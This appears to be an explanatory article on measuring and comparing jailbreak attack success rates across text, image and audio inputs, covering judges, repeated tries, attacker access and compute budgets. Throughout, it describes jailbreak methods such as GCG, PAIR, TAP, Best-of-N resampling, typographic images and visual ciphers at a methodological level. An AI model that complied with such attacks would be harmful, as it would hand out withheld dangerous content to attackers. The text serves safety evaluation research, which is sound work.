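# Comparing jailbreak strength fairly across text, image and audio inputs

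## What is compared when jailbreaks through text, images and audio are ranked?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce an answer its developers trained it to withhold, such as instructions for a crime. Early jailbreaks were text, because early chatbots read nothing else. Many current models also accept images and audio, and an attacker can put the harmful request, or the trick that disguises it, into any of these. The input type that carries the attack is its channel. Researchers often rank the three channels by how many attacks succeed, and many conclude that models are easier to attack through images and audio than through text. But the counts depend on more than the channel. For example, an attacker who gets five tries will look stronger than one who gets a single try, whatever the channel.

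### Counting successes

Researchers usually compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate (ASR). *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it for jailbreaks as the proportion of cases in which the model's output gets past its safety rules. In practice, a researcher runs the attack on a list of harmful requests and divides the number that drew a harmful answer by the total number of requests. If 30 out of 100 requests draw harmful answers, the ASR is 30%.

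A judge decides which answers count as harmful. The judge can be a person but is often another language model, since a single experiment may produce thousands of answers. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used three language models as judges. Each gave every answer one of four grades: refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance or compliance. The final grade was the majority grade, or the lowest grade if there was no majority. Only full compliance counted as a success.

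The "misunderstanding" grade matters when comparing channels because it separates comprehension failures from refusals. When a model misreads a picture and talks about something irrelevant, that is only weak evidence that it is safe, because a model that read the picture correctly might have answered. Misunderstanding is also hard to grade. All three judges agreed in 84.3% of 3,975 runs, and their most common disagreement was between misunderstanding and compliance.

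Azulay and colleagues also gave each request five tries and counted a success if any of them worked. This is a best-of-K score with K equal to 5, whereas a one-shot score allows a single try. If each try has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Each try also uses one target call, meaning one answer generated by the attacked model.

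*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) checked an automatic judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, against human raters on 97 answers. They agreed 94.8% of the time, and all five errors were safe answers that the judge had counted as harmful. Errors of that size would not overturn a gap of 30 points between two channels. But the choice of judge can sometimes reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recounts a case in which a jailbreak scored 24% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a judge built on ChatGPT, the same jailbreak scored 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look weaker than Sonnet.

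### What the attacker can see

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. In a passage on privacy attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the usual distinction between white-box attackers, who know the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box attackers, who can only send it queries. For jailbreaks, white-box access helps mainly by letting attackers compute gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each number in the input would change the chance of a particular answer.

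Gradients are easier to use on images than on text. An attacker can repeatedly adjust every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that helps the attack. Words come from a fixed list, with no word halfway between two others, so the attacker has to search among whole replacements. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this difference between continuous and discrete inputs as a reason new channels open new ways to jailbreak.

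A black-box attacker can get some of the same benefit through a transfer attack, which *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) describes as building the attack on a proxy model and then applying it to an unseen target. The attacker has full access to the proxy but no access to the target's internals. A paper that compares a white-box image attack with a black-box text attack is therefore comparing two attackers at least as much as two input types.

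### How words, pixels and sound reach the same model

A typical multimodal model is built around a language model. The language model processes a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that are all the same length, so the system must first convert every input into vectors of that length.

Text has the shortest route. A tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up one vector, called an embedding, for each token. Qwen3.5-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts text, images, audio and video, has a vocabulary of 250,000 entries (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026).

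Images go through an encoder. In Qwen3.8, a related model that *ResVision* (2026) examines, the process has these steps:

1. The encoder cuts the picture into patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector.
2. A stack of transformer layers lets every patch's vector take in information from the others.
3. A small network merges each 2×2 block of patches into one visual token, which therefore covers 32×32 pixels.

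Google's Gemma 3 follows a similar plan, with a fixed number of visual tokens per image. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it divides an 896×896-pixel image into 4,096 patches, averages these down to 256 visual tokens, and projects the tokens to the width of the language model's own vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the older Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. Qwen3-VL also feeds visual information from several layers of the encoder into matching layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

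Qwen3.5-Omni converts a recording to 16,000 samples per second, then computes a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder shortens this sixteenfold, so each frame covers about 160 milliseconds. Naver's HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni uses a different design, receiving audio both as continuous vectors and as discrete tokens from a codebook of 6,561 (*HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*, 2026).

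*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents text and audio together as a single sequence of n text vectors and m audio vectors. Each vector has d numbers, so the language model receives one input of size (n + m) × d. According to the paper, developers typically first train the audio encoder to place audio vectors where the vectors for the matching text would lie, while keeping the language model fixed. They then train everything jointly.

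The same request can reach the language model in very different forms. A twelve-word sentence might be fifteen text tokens. Shown as written words in an image, called a typographic image, it becomes 256 visual tokens in Gemma 3. Read aloud in four seconds, it becomes about 25 audio frames in Qwen3.5-Omni. A model that learned to refuse the text version may or may not refuse the image and audio versions.

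Some voice products don send sound to the language model. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes a chained pipeline in which one component transcribes the speech, a text model writes a reply, and another component reads it aloud. The developer can run policy checks on the transcript before the text model responds. In such a system, the speaker's tone or background noise can help an attacker only by changing the transcript. Chen and colleagues treat this as the extreme case, in which a jailbreak that works in text is certain to work in speech, although that assumes an accurate transcript. The guide also describes an alternative in which a single model interprets the audio directly, which makes it possible to attack the model through the sound itself.

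These designs can be more alike than they look. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared three direct-audio models with pipelines that transcribed the speech and passed the text to the same language model that each was built on. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its pipeline. When sorting news by topic, the two had an agreement of 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its pipeline, scoring 0.54 on judging sentiment. When Billa erased the text-like information from the internal states of both models, their accuracy fell to almost nothing. The results suggest that some "direct" models transcribe speech internally, but none of the tasks was a jailbreak, so how such models refuse remains an open question.

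### Three meanings of "images are weaker than text"

Even with the same judge and the same access, "images are weaker than text" can mean several things. It can mean that the model refuses less often when the same request arrives as an image. It can mean that the best image attack beats the best text attack when both use the same resources, which is the sense closest to the choice an attacker faces. Or it can mean that adding image input makes a model that already accepts text riskier. The invented figures below, for 100 harmful requests put to each of three imaginary models, show how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

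| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals when the plain request is text | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Refusals when the plain request is an image | 70 | 95 | 96 |
| Successes of the best text attack | 70 | 45 | 40 |
| Successes of the best image attack, same cost | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Successes when the attacker may use both channels, same total cost | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| **Does the model refuse images less often?** | Yes | No | No |
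| **Does the best image attack beat the best text attack?** | No | No | Yes |
| **Does image input add risk?** | No | Yes | Yes |

Model A often complies with harmful requests in plain images, but a capable attacker does better with text and gains nothing from adding images, so disabling image input would not hinder that attacker. Image attacks on Model B are weaker than text attacks overall, but they succeed on some requests where text attacks fail, so an attacker who can use both succeeds on more requests. Model C refuses most harmful requests in plain images, but a well-made image attack still works. If the best image attack beats the best text attack with the same resources, image input must add risk, because the attacker can choose to use only images. Image input can also add risk when image attacks are weaker overall, as in Model B.

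Real studies also differ in what they compare. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 972 requests, each in a text-only version and a version that combined text with an image, and compared how often models refused the unsafe ones. With the image, the refusal rate fell by about 26 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 22 for Google's Gemini-3-Flash. When asked, both models said the two versions had the same intent for at least 97% of the unsafe requests, which suggests that the image did not keep them from noticing the harm. These results are pretty good evidence of a gap in refusals, but weaker evidence about harm, since an answer can be vague or incomplete without being a refusal.

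*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. People rated answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models to 363 scenarios, each with a text-only and a text-and-image version. The ASR was 26.0% for text and 24.4% with an image, and the statistical analysis found no credible overall effect of the channel. But these pairs were different, because experienced testers had already wrapped the requests in a strategy such as role play, and in 211 of the 363 image versions the harmful text stayed as text, next to a harmless picture. The study is therefore better evidence on whether an image helps an existing attack than on whether a model is less strict when the request itself moves into the image.

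The ranking can also depend on whether attacks are compared by success rate or by number of queries. *IDEATOR* (2024) separately tested the text and image parts of attacks that combined the two. The image parts needed fewer queries per success than the text parts but were generally less effective, and the combined attacks had the highest ASR with the fewest queries. Because the parts came from combined attacks, neither was necessarily the strongest possible attack of its type. Still, the combined result is what one would expect if image input adds risk even though images alone are the weaker attack.

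### The two positions

Some researchers hold that safety training done on text fails to carry over to other kinds of input. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that safety training is commonly strongest for text and that other inputs offer a way around it. Azulay and colleagues reach a similar view from attacks that worked better as images than as text, and they want developers to treat vision as a separate safety target. Zhang and colleagues studied four open models and found that harmful text produced internal states on the side of a boundary where the model refuses, while most harmful image inputs ended up on the other side. When they artificially pushed image inputs across the boundary, the models refused even harmless requests. If they are right, the models can still refuse, but images mostly fail to trigger refusal.

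Others hold that text remains the strongest route because text attacks are more developed. Chen and colleagues describe text jailbreaks as far more mature and diverse than audio ones, and found that reading them aloud often matched or beat attacks designed for audio. *JailBreakV* (2024) similarly found that text jailbreaks beat its image attacks on an earlier generation of models, and that the accompanying picture hardly mattered. On the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, one family of text jailbreaks succeeded 62% to 65% of the time whether the image was natural, generated, blank or noise. If text leads because more work has gone into text attacks, its lead could shrink as image and audio attacks improve. This explanation is also compatible with a real gap in refusals, since a model can be easier to fool with a plain image and still be more vulnerable to a good text jailbreak, as Model A is.

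## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

Both positions rest on attack success rates from studies that used different requests, judges and numbers of tries, so comparing those rates can be misleading. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that jailbreak researchers often make this kind of mistake. They liken it to calling one drug better than another because more of its patients were alive after two years than the other drug's patients were after three.

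### What an ASR estimates

An ASR of 40% describes what happened when someone ran an attack on a particular list of requests. Researchers usually want to know something more general, namely how likely the attack is to succeed on requests of that kind. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this probability has no definite value until the researcher settles:

- the success criterion, meaning which answers count as harmful
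- the distribution of requests, meaning what kinds of harmful request the result should apply to, and in what proportions
- the attack conditions, such as the attacker's access, the number of tries and the model's settings

Let P be a request from that distribution, and R the answer the attack obtains under those conditions. Let s(R, P) equal 1 if the answer meets the success criterion and 0 otherwise. The ASR is then an estimate of α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1].

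Two attack success rates (ASRs) support a conclusion about which attack is better if they meet two conditions. The quantities they estimate, written α, must be worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. Each ASR must also be an accurate estimate of its own α, which the paper calls measurement validity. Collecting more data won't fix a failure of either condition. A drug trial with a million patients would give very precise results, but they still wouldn't be comparable if one were measured at two years and the other at three.

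The choice of requests can by itself make an ASR misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests that an earlier benchmark had filed under forbidden political activities. They found that answering clearly broke OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two. A high ASR on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. They also object to comparing ASRs across types of harm, because nobody has checked that the requests about crime are as hard to get answered as the requests about adult content. The same objection applies to comparing input channels. If an image benchmark contains milder requests than a text benchmark, the model will seem easier to jailbreak through images even if it treats both channels identically.

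### One try against 392

Their main example compares two text attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The researchers who introduced Generation Exploitation reported an ASR of 0.89 for it, against 0.31 for GCG, an older attack that uses gradients to find a string of characters to add to the request. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

GCG got one answer per request. Generation Exploitation left the request unchanged and collected 392 answers, eight under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. A scoring model then chose the most promising answer, and the judge evaluated only that one. So 0.31 estimates how often a single answer is harmful, while 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful.

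An attack's success rate can rise quickly with the number of tries. If each independent try on a request works with probability p, at least one of K tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 0.05, the attack scores 5% with one try and about 23% with five. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG credit for any success among 392 of the 500 strings it produced during its search. With 392 independent tries, even a p of 0.01 gives a success rate of 98%.

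In a partial rerun of the experiment, the one-shot ASR on the 13B model stayed near 20% under almost all settings, while the best-of-49 ASR rose as the answers became more random. Most settings made the answers more varied without making a typical answer more harmful, and an attacker with 49 tries benefits from variety.

An attacker can sometimes succeed by just repeating a request. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and got an ASR of 0.83. The study that first used these requests tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each. Its best ASR on this model was 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6.

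The 0.83 probably overestimates real harm. In the earlier study, the model complied with 31% of these requests on the first try without a jailbreak, and some of them were hardly harmful. The classifier behind the 0.83 also counts too many responses as successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent the same model 50 other requests 100 times each, again without a jailbreak. The classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes, a search for refusal phrases counted 100%, and a language model with a stricter scoring guide counted 50%. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%.

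Still, with a single try per request, none of those automatic judges counted any successes on the same 50 requests. So repetition works as an attack, though the size of the measured effect depends on the judge. An image attack that gets five tries should have to beat the plain text request asked five times, not just once. Otherwise the researcher may credit the image with the effect of the extra tries.

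### Why the ranking can change with the number of tries

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K holds for one request with a fixed p. It does not generally hold for an average over many requests, because p varies from request to request. The table shows three imaginary attacks, each with a one-shot ASR of 5%.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 5% | 23% | 92% |
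| 10% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 100% on one request in twenty, 0% on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a given average p, the ASR grows fastest with repeated tries when every request has the same p, so putting the average into the formula gives an upper limit. For example, the visual cipher of Azulay and colleagues, which writes the request in symbols and supplies a key, scored 15.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5 with one try. If every request had been equally vulnerable, five independent tries would have given about 56%, but the measured ASR was 40.9%.

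This means one attack can be ahead after one try and behind after many. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found such a case with two text attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that randomly changed the spelling and formatting of the request was behind a more elaborate attack after one try but overtook it within 15 tries.

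They model the spread of p across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The first of its two parameters, a, is small when many requests have a p close to zero, which makes them nearly immune. For large K, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to K^(−a), so extra tries help more slowly when a is small. With 100 tries per request, their method predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. If one channel has a smaller a than another, no single value of K summarizes the two fairly. An ASR-budget curve avoids the need to choose one by showing the ASR at every budget.

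Tries can also depend on each other. Some attacks use each refusal to revise the next attempt, so the formula does not describe them. Nguyen and colleagues compared one such attack, which repeatedly rephrases the request, with one that hides the request in a story. They first gave rephrasing five separate searches of up to five rounds each and the story attack one answer. On the open model Vicuna, rephrasing succeeded 64% of the time and the story attack 32%. When each attack could use at most five answers, rephrasing succeeded 16% of the time and the story attack 66%. This change also cut the number of rephrasing searches from five to one, so the number of answers alone does not explain the reversal.

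*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all K tries work, to test how reliable an attack is. Under this rule the ASR falls as K grows, instead of rising. A request with a p of 0.9 scores 0.9⁵, or 59%, at five tries, where best-of-five would give almost 100%. Both numbers are called attack success rate, but a reader who compares an image result under one rule with a text result under the other will learn nothing about the channels.

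### When the judge errs more on one channel

Suppose now that two studies match in all these ways and even use the same judge. The judge still makes mistakes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true one-shot success rate is α, the expected ASR is:

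E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The first term is the real successes that the judge labels correctly, and the second is the failures that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have an α of 0.5, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One model gets an expected ASR of 0.46 and the other 0.60. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. So equal overall judge accuracy on two sets of answers does not make the comparison fair.

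The same thing can happen between channels. In the invented example below, the judge counts some failed image attacks as successes and misses some successful audio attacks.

| | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Judge's TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Expected ASR** | **30.5%** | **37.5%** | **24.5%** |

The image attack is actually the least successful of the three, but it has the highest ASR. The text and audio attacks are equally successful, even though audio appears six points safer.

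Errors like these can arise when a model receives an image of a harmful request and only copies out the words or describes the picture. The answer then contains harmful vocabulary and no refusal, so a judge that doesn't check whether it actually helps may count it as a success. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar in text, with an attack that translates requests into languages rare in training data. Its average ASR was 96.0% under the search for refusal phrases and 2.7% under the stricter language-model judge. When they read the 50 final answers from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. For audio, a judge that reads a faulty transcript of a spoken answer could miss harmful details.

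More tries make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of passing at least one of 50 failed tries. An attack that never works could therefore get an ASR of almost 40%, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers evidence that this happens in practice. The study collected 6,642 human labels for four open models' answers to text attacks. In one comparison, an attack that relies on a very large number of tries had the highest ASR under the automatic judge. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

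The correction is rough and probably overcorrects for requests with several flagged answers, since only one of them has to be real. The study also reports that common judges did little better than chance, but people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. Those answers are hard to judge, and a judge would do better on a mixture that included plain refusals. The study's finding that the judges' accuracy varied with both the attack and the model is more relevant to comparing channels.

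A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate: α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the error rates estimated from a sample of human-labelled answers. For the image attack above, it gives (0.375 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), which is the correct 25%.

But the labelled sample has to come from the same channel as the attack. A researcher who measured the judge's errors only on text would calculate (0.375 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 38%, for the image attack, which would slightly increase the false lead of images over text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing error rates does more damage as TPR − FPR gets smaller, because the formula divides by it. In a test that compared two models on exam questions, shared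 error rates gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. Fiedler's tests did not involve jailbreaks, but the algebra is the same. A fair comparison therefore needs human labels for each channel, and ideally for each attack.

### Understanding the request and complying with it

Even with a perfect judge, comprehension failures can distort a comparison, and they matter much more for images and audio than for text. If a model can give a harmful answer to a request only when it has understood the request, then:

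Pr(success) = Pr(understood) × Pr(complied, given that it understood)

Suppose a model understands every request in text and complies with 30% of them. When the same requests are given as images, it understands 60% of them and complies with 45% of those it understands.

| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | 100% | 60% |
| Complied, once understood | 30% | 45% |
| **Raw ASR** | **30%** | **27%** |

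Text attacks have the higher raw ASR, but the model complies with a larger share of the requests it understands when they arrive as images. Raw ASR matters to someone attacking this model today, since an attack that the model cannot read is useless. Compliance among understood requests is better evidence of whether safety training carries over to images, and of what might happen later. If a new version of the model read images better and changed in no other way, image ASR would overtake text ASR once the model understood more than two thirds of the image requests, and would reach 45% if it understood them all.

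The second figure can mislead, though, because the requests that the model understands as images may not be typical. They may be shorter or milder, for example. Suppose the model also complies with 45% of those 60 requests when they arrive as text, and with only 7.5% of the other 40. Its overall text ASR is then 27 + 3 = 30%, as before, yet the model is no less strict with images than with text. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare text and image versions of the same understood requests, not only the two averages.

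Comprehension also affects how much extra tries help. If the model misreads an image by chance, it may read it correctly on another try. But if it misreads the same 40 of 100 requests every time, the best-of-K ASR can't exceed 60%, however large K is.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, measured this split on 16 models. They worded 272 harmful requests in several ways and either typed the result or wrote it inside an image, with a related picture in both cases. The ASR, calculated as a share of answers rather than requests, was 50.70% for typed requests and 40.59% for requests written in an image. The models misread 0.37% of the typed requests and 4.14% of those in images. Excluding the misread cases raised the ASRs to 50.89% and 42.34%, which narrowed the gap from about 10 points to about 9. Misreading therefore explained only a small part of the gap for plain writing in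 an image. It can matter more for harder visual puzzles, such as the riddles that Azulay and colleagues tested.

GPT-5, the judge in this study, agreed with human experts on 96.3% of decisions about misreading. But only about 2% of all answers were misread, so a judge that never reported misreading would also agree most of the time on a typical sample. A score that weights the misread and correctly read groups equally was 0.85, which is still good. The judge also cannot tell from a short refusal whether the model read the request. The study's misreading label covers behavior such as copying out the image or giving a meaningless answer, so a model that refused an image it had not understood would probably count as having understood it. That would make the model look stricter with images than it is. Asking the model separately to transcribe each image would test its reading more directly.

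### The strongest attack may be one that nobody has tried

So far the comparison has been between particular attacks, but an attacker wants to know which channel offers the best attack for a given budget. For a channel c and a budget b, the channel's weakness can be written as:

W(c, b) = max α(x), over all attacks x that use channel c and cost at most b

Nobody can test every possible attack, so the best attack found gives only a lower bound on W, and that bound depends on how thoroughly researchers have searched. Similarly, Chouldechova and colleagues note that an ASR based on the best of several options generally rises with the number of options.

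Differences in research effort alone can produce a large gap in attack success rates. Suppose two channels are equally weak, and the success rate of a new attack on either is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 60%. If researchers try 40 attacks through text and four through audio, the best text attack will succeed about 59% of the time on average, and the best audio attack about 48%. Text would lead by more than ten points only because researchers had tried more attacks on it. This is the main difficulty with concluding from today's records that text is the weaker channel, since researchers have been working on text jailbreaks for longer.

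The opposite conclusion has the same problem. When a new image attack beats every text attack in a paper, W for images must be at least as high as that attack's success rate, assuming it was measured accurately. But the paper has not shown that W for text is lower, because a better text attack may be undiscovered or missing from the comparison. Testing matched pairs, two versions of one attack idea that differ only in channel, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since an idea refined for images may work less well in text.

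When researchers test several attacks, they can report the success rate of the best single attack or the share of requests on which at least one attack works. Suppose one image attack works on 30 requests out of 100 and another works on 30 different ones. The best single attack scores 30%, but an attacker who tries both scores 60%. A paper that reports the combined rate for images and the best single attack's rate for text gives the image attacker more tries.

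Selecting the attack with the highest score can also inflate that score, so the reported number may not be a lower bound. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 30% on every request, and each is tested once on 50 requests, the highest of the 20 scores will typically be about 42% by luck. The remedy is to choose the best attack on one set of requests and report its ASR on a fresh set. This matters most for whichever channel had more attacks to choose from.

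## How can attackers' access and spending be matched across channels?

The definition of W(c, b) doesn't specify what the budget b measures. It could be number of tries, computation, time or money, and an attack that uses little of one can use a lot of another. The budget also doesn't cover access, so two attackers with the same budget are still unequal if only one can compute the model's gradients.

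### Access has no exchange rate

A black-box attacker can learn some of what gradients would show by sending many queries, but the number needed depends on the model and the attack. Researchers therefore can't add access to an attacker's budget as a fixed number of queries. They have to hold access constant, by comparing white-box image attacks with white-box text attacks on the same model, and black-box attacks with black-box attacks.

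Those two labels are also broad. One black-box attacker may be able to read each refusal and revise the next attempt, while another must prepare everything in advance. An attacker who can upload a picture and type a message has more freedom than one who can only upload the picture.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing jailbreaks on language models, explains that some attacks may find token sequences that a chat service's users can't enter. These attacks search directly over tokens, but users can only type text, and there may be no text that the tokeniser would turn into the sequence found. In 3,000 runs of GCG, a gradient-based text attack, a stricter filter caught 2% more of these unreachable sequences than earlier filters did, and the change affected 94% of the runs. An image attack has a similar problem if it needs exact pixel values and the service compresses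 or resizes uploads.

A fair comparison groups transfer attacks with black-box attacks and names the proxy model used to build them, because success on the proxy may not predict success on the target. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, used GCG to build attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. Within ten steps, the attacks succeeded on 99% of requests to that model, but on only 15% when transferred to the larger Qwen3-8B.

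### What each cost scale leaves out

Once access is the same, researchers can choose among at least five scales for spending.

| Scale | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Answers generated by the attacked model | The length of each input and answer, and all work done before the call |
| Attacker-model calls | Times a helper model writes or revises the attack | The size of the helper model, and human effort |
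| FLOPs | Arithmetic done by all the models involved | Who does the computing, and how often the attacker risks detection |
| Elapsed time | Hours or seconds from start to finish | The hardware, and how many tries ran at once |
| Money | What the attacker pays | Price changes, discounts and differences between providers |

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The number of FLOPs an attack uses does not depend on the speed of the hardware, but the time it takes does. Time also depends on whether attempts must be made in order. An attacker can send random variations of a request all at once, but one who revises each attempt based on the last refusal has to wait for every answer. Delay probably matters most for audio attacks on live conversations.

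The toolbox in *AdversariaLLM* records queries, elapsed time and FLOPs, and separates the resources used to find an attack from those used to sample answers to it. GCG uses most of its resources on the search, while an attack that just retries random variations uses nearly all of them on sampling. A single total would hide that difference. Only one of the four other toolboxes the paper lists tracks any budget, and it records just the elapsed time of a whole run.

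In that toolbox, a "query" is a forward pass, meaning one run of an input through the model, whether or not the model writes an answer. GCG can use more than a hundred forward passes to choose the attack for a single answer, so its query count can't be compared directly with another paper's count of target calls.

### Giving every attack the same number of target calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every black-box attack the same maximum number of calls to the target model, B, for each request. Refusals, blocked answers and practice runs all count as calls, and a batch of ten answers counts as ten. An attack stops when it has used all B calls or when the judge finds a success.

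The main measure is ASR@B, the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within B calls. It is a best-of-K score with K equal to B, but it also covers attacks that adapt to earlier answers.

The second measure, average target calls, is the mean number of calls the attack used per request, counting each failed request as B calls. Suppose B is 10 and the attack is tried on four requests. It succeeds on the first at call 1, the second at call 3 and the third at call 6, and fails on the fourth. Its ASR@5 is 50%, its ASR@10 is 75%, and it averages (1 + 3 + 6 + 10) / 4 = 5 calls. If B were 100 and the attack still failed on the fourth request, the average would rise to 27.5 with the same results on the other three, so averages are comparable only when B is the same.

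He and colleagues re-tested 11 text attacks under this rule, including TAP, which uses an attacker model to write many versions of a request and discard the weak ones, and Best-of-N, which resends the request with random changes to its characters. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, TAP led 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 calls, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

The second lead is only nine requests out of 200, and the paper warns against reading much into small gaps at a single budget. But the same crossover appeared on a second list of requests, averaged over five models. TAP led 36.4% to 27.2% after 5 calls, the two attacks tied at 59.6% after 30, and Best-of-N led 78.6% to 71.6% after 100. PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request, ranked last of eight attacks after 1 call, third after 5 and sixth after 100.

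The crossover does not happen on every model. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the first list of requests, Best-of-N reached 54.5% after 100 calls, compared with 85.0% for TAP. In comparisons of image and text attacks, the budget at which one overtakes the other, if it ever does, is therefore likely to vary by model.

Some attacks also can't use a large budget. If the model's answers aren't random, an attack with eight fixed templates has nothing new to try after eight calls, so its score at 100 calls equals its score at eight. Likewise, an image attack that makes one fixed picture per request can't improve after its first call. Comparing it with a text attack at 100 calls is fair for measuring what an attacker with 100 calls can achieve, but comparing them at one call gives better evidence of which single input is stronger.

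Counting only target calls also leaves out calls to the attacker model. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the ReNeLLM attack reached a 60% attack success rate with a limit of one target call per request, but it averaged 17.46 attacker-model calls because it often rewrote the request several times before sending it. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls to reach 60% but averaged only 7.14 attacker-model calls. ReNeLLM is therefore better for an attacker who fears being banned from a service, while PAIR is better for one who can query the target freely but has to pay for the attacker model.

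### Putting all the computing on one scale

Ehghaghi and colleagues count FLOPs instead. They take the idea from classical security, where the strength of a system is the computing effort needed to break it. To estimate the computing for one forward pass, they use a standard approximation:

C ≈ 2NL

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens it processes. The factor of 2 counts roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. An 8-billion-parameter model that processes 1,000 tokens uses about 16 trillion FLOPs, or 16 TFLOPs. Computing gradients adds about twice the FLOPs of a forward pass. The total for an attack includes the FLOPs used by the target model, any attacker model and the judge.

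A risk-compute curve plots attack success rate (ASR) against the average compute spent per request up to that point in the attack. To compare curves, the paper reports the compute to 50% risk, which is the average compute per request at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests. This figure is infinite if the attack doesn't reach 50% within its budget.

Three attacks on the final version of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, had very different costs:

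| Attack | How it works | Compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | ASR after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | Picks at random from fixed disguises | 25.7 | 90% |
| PAIR | An attacker model rewrites the request | 72.4 | 79% |
| GCG | Uses gradients to search for added text | 503.6 | 54% |

GCG used about 20 times as much compute as JailBroken, mainly because each step tests 128 candidate changes inside the model. Ten steps is a short run for GCG, which produced 500 strings in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. The result is good evidence that GCG uses a lot of compute at small budgets, but weak evidence about how well it performs at large ones.

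The absolute figures are less reliable than the ordering. The paper gives the judge's input as roughly 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per answer, and the judge has 8 billion parameters. By the formula, judging one answer would take at least 28.8 TFLOPs, which is more than the 25.7 reported for everything JailBroken does to reach 50%. One of these numbers must be wrong or measured differently. Either way, GCG would still use by far the most compute, since by the formula its search alone takes around 200 TFLOPs per step.

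### The argument over a single scale

He et al. have two objections to ranking black-box attacks by FLOPs. The first is that the total combines resources that attackers can't exchange. Someone with plenty of spare computing at home may still reach a query limit or lose an account after too many suspicious queries, and two attacks with equal FLOPs can require very different numbers of those queries. The second is that outsiders can usually only estimate how much computing a closed model uses, whereas they can count its answers exactly.

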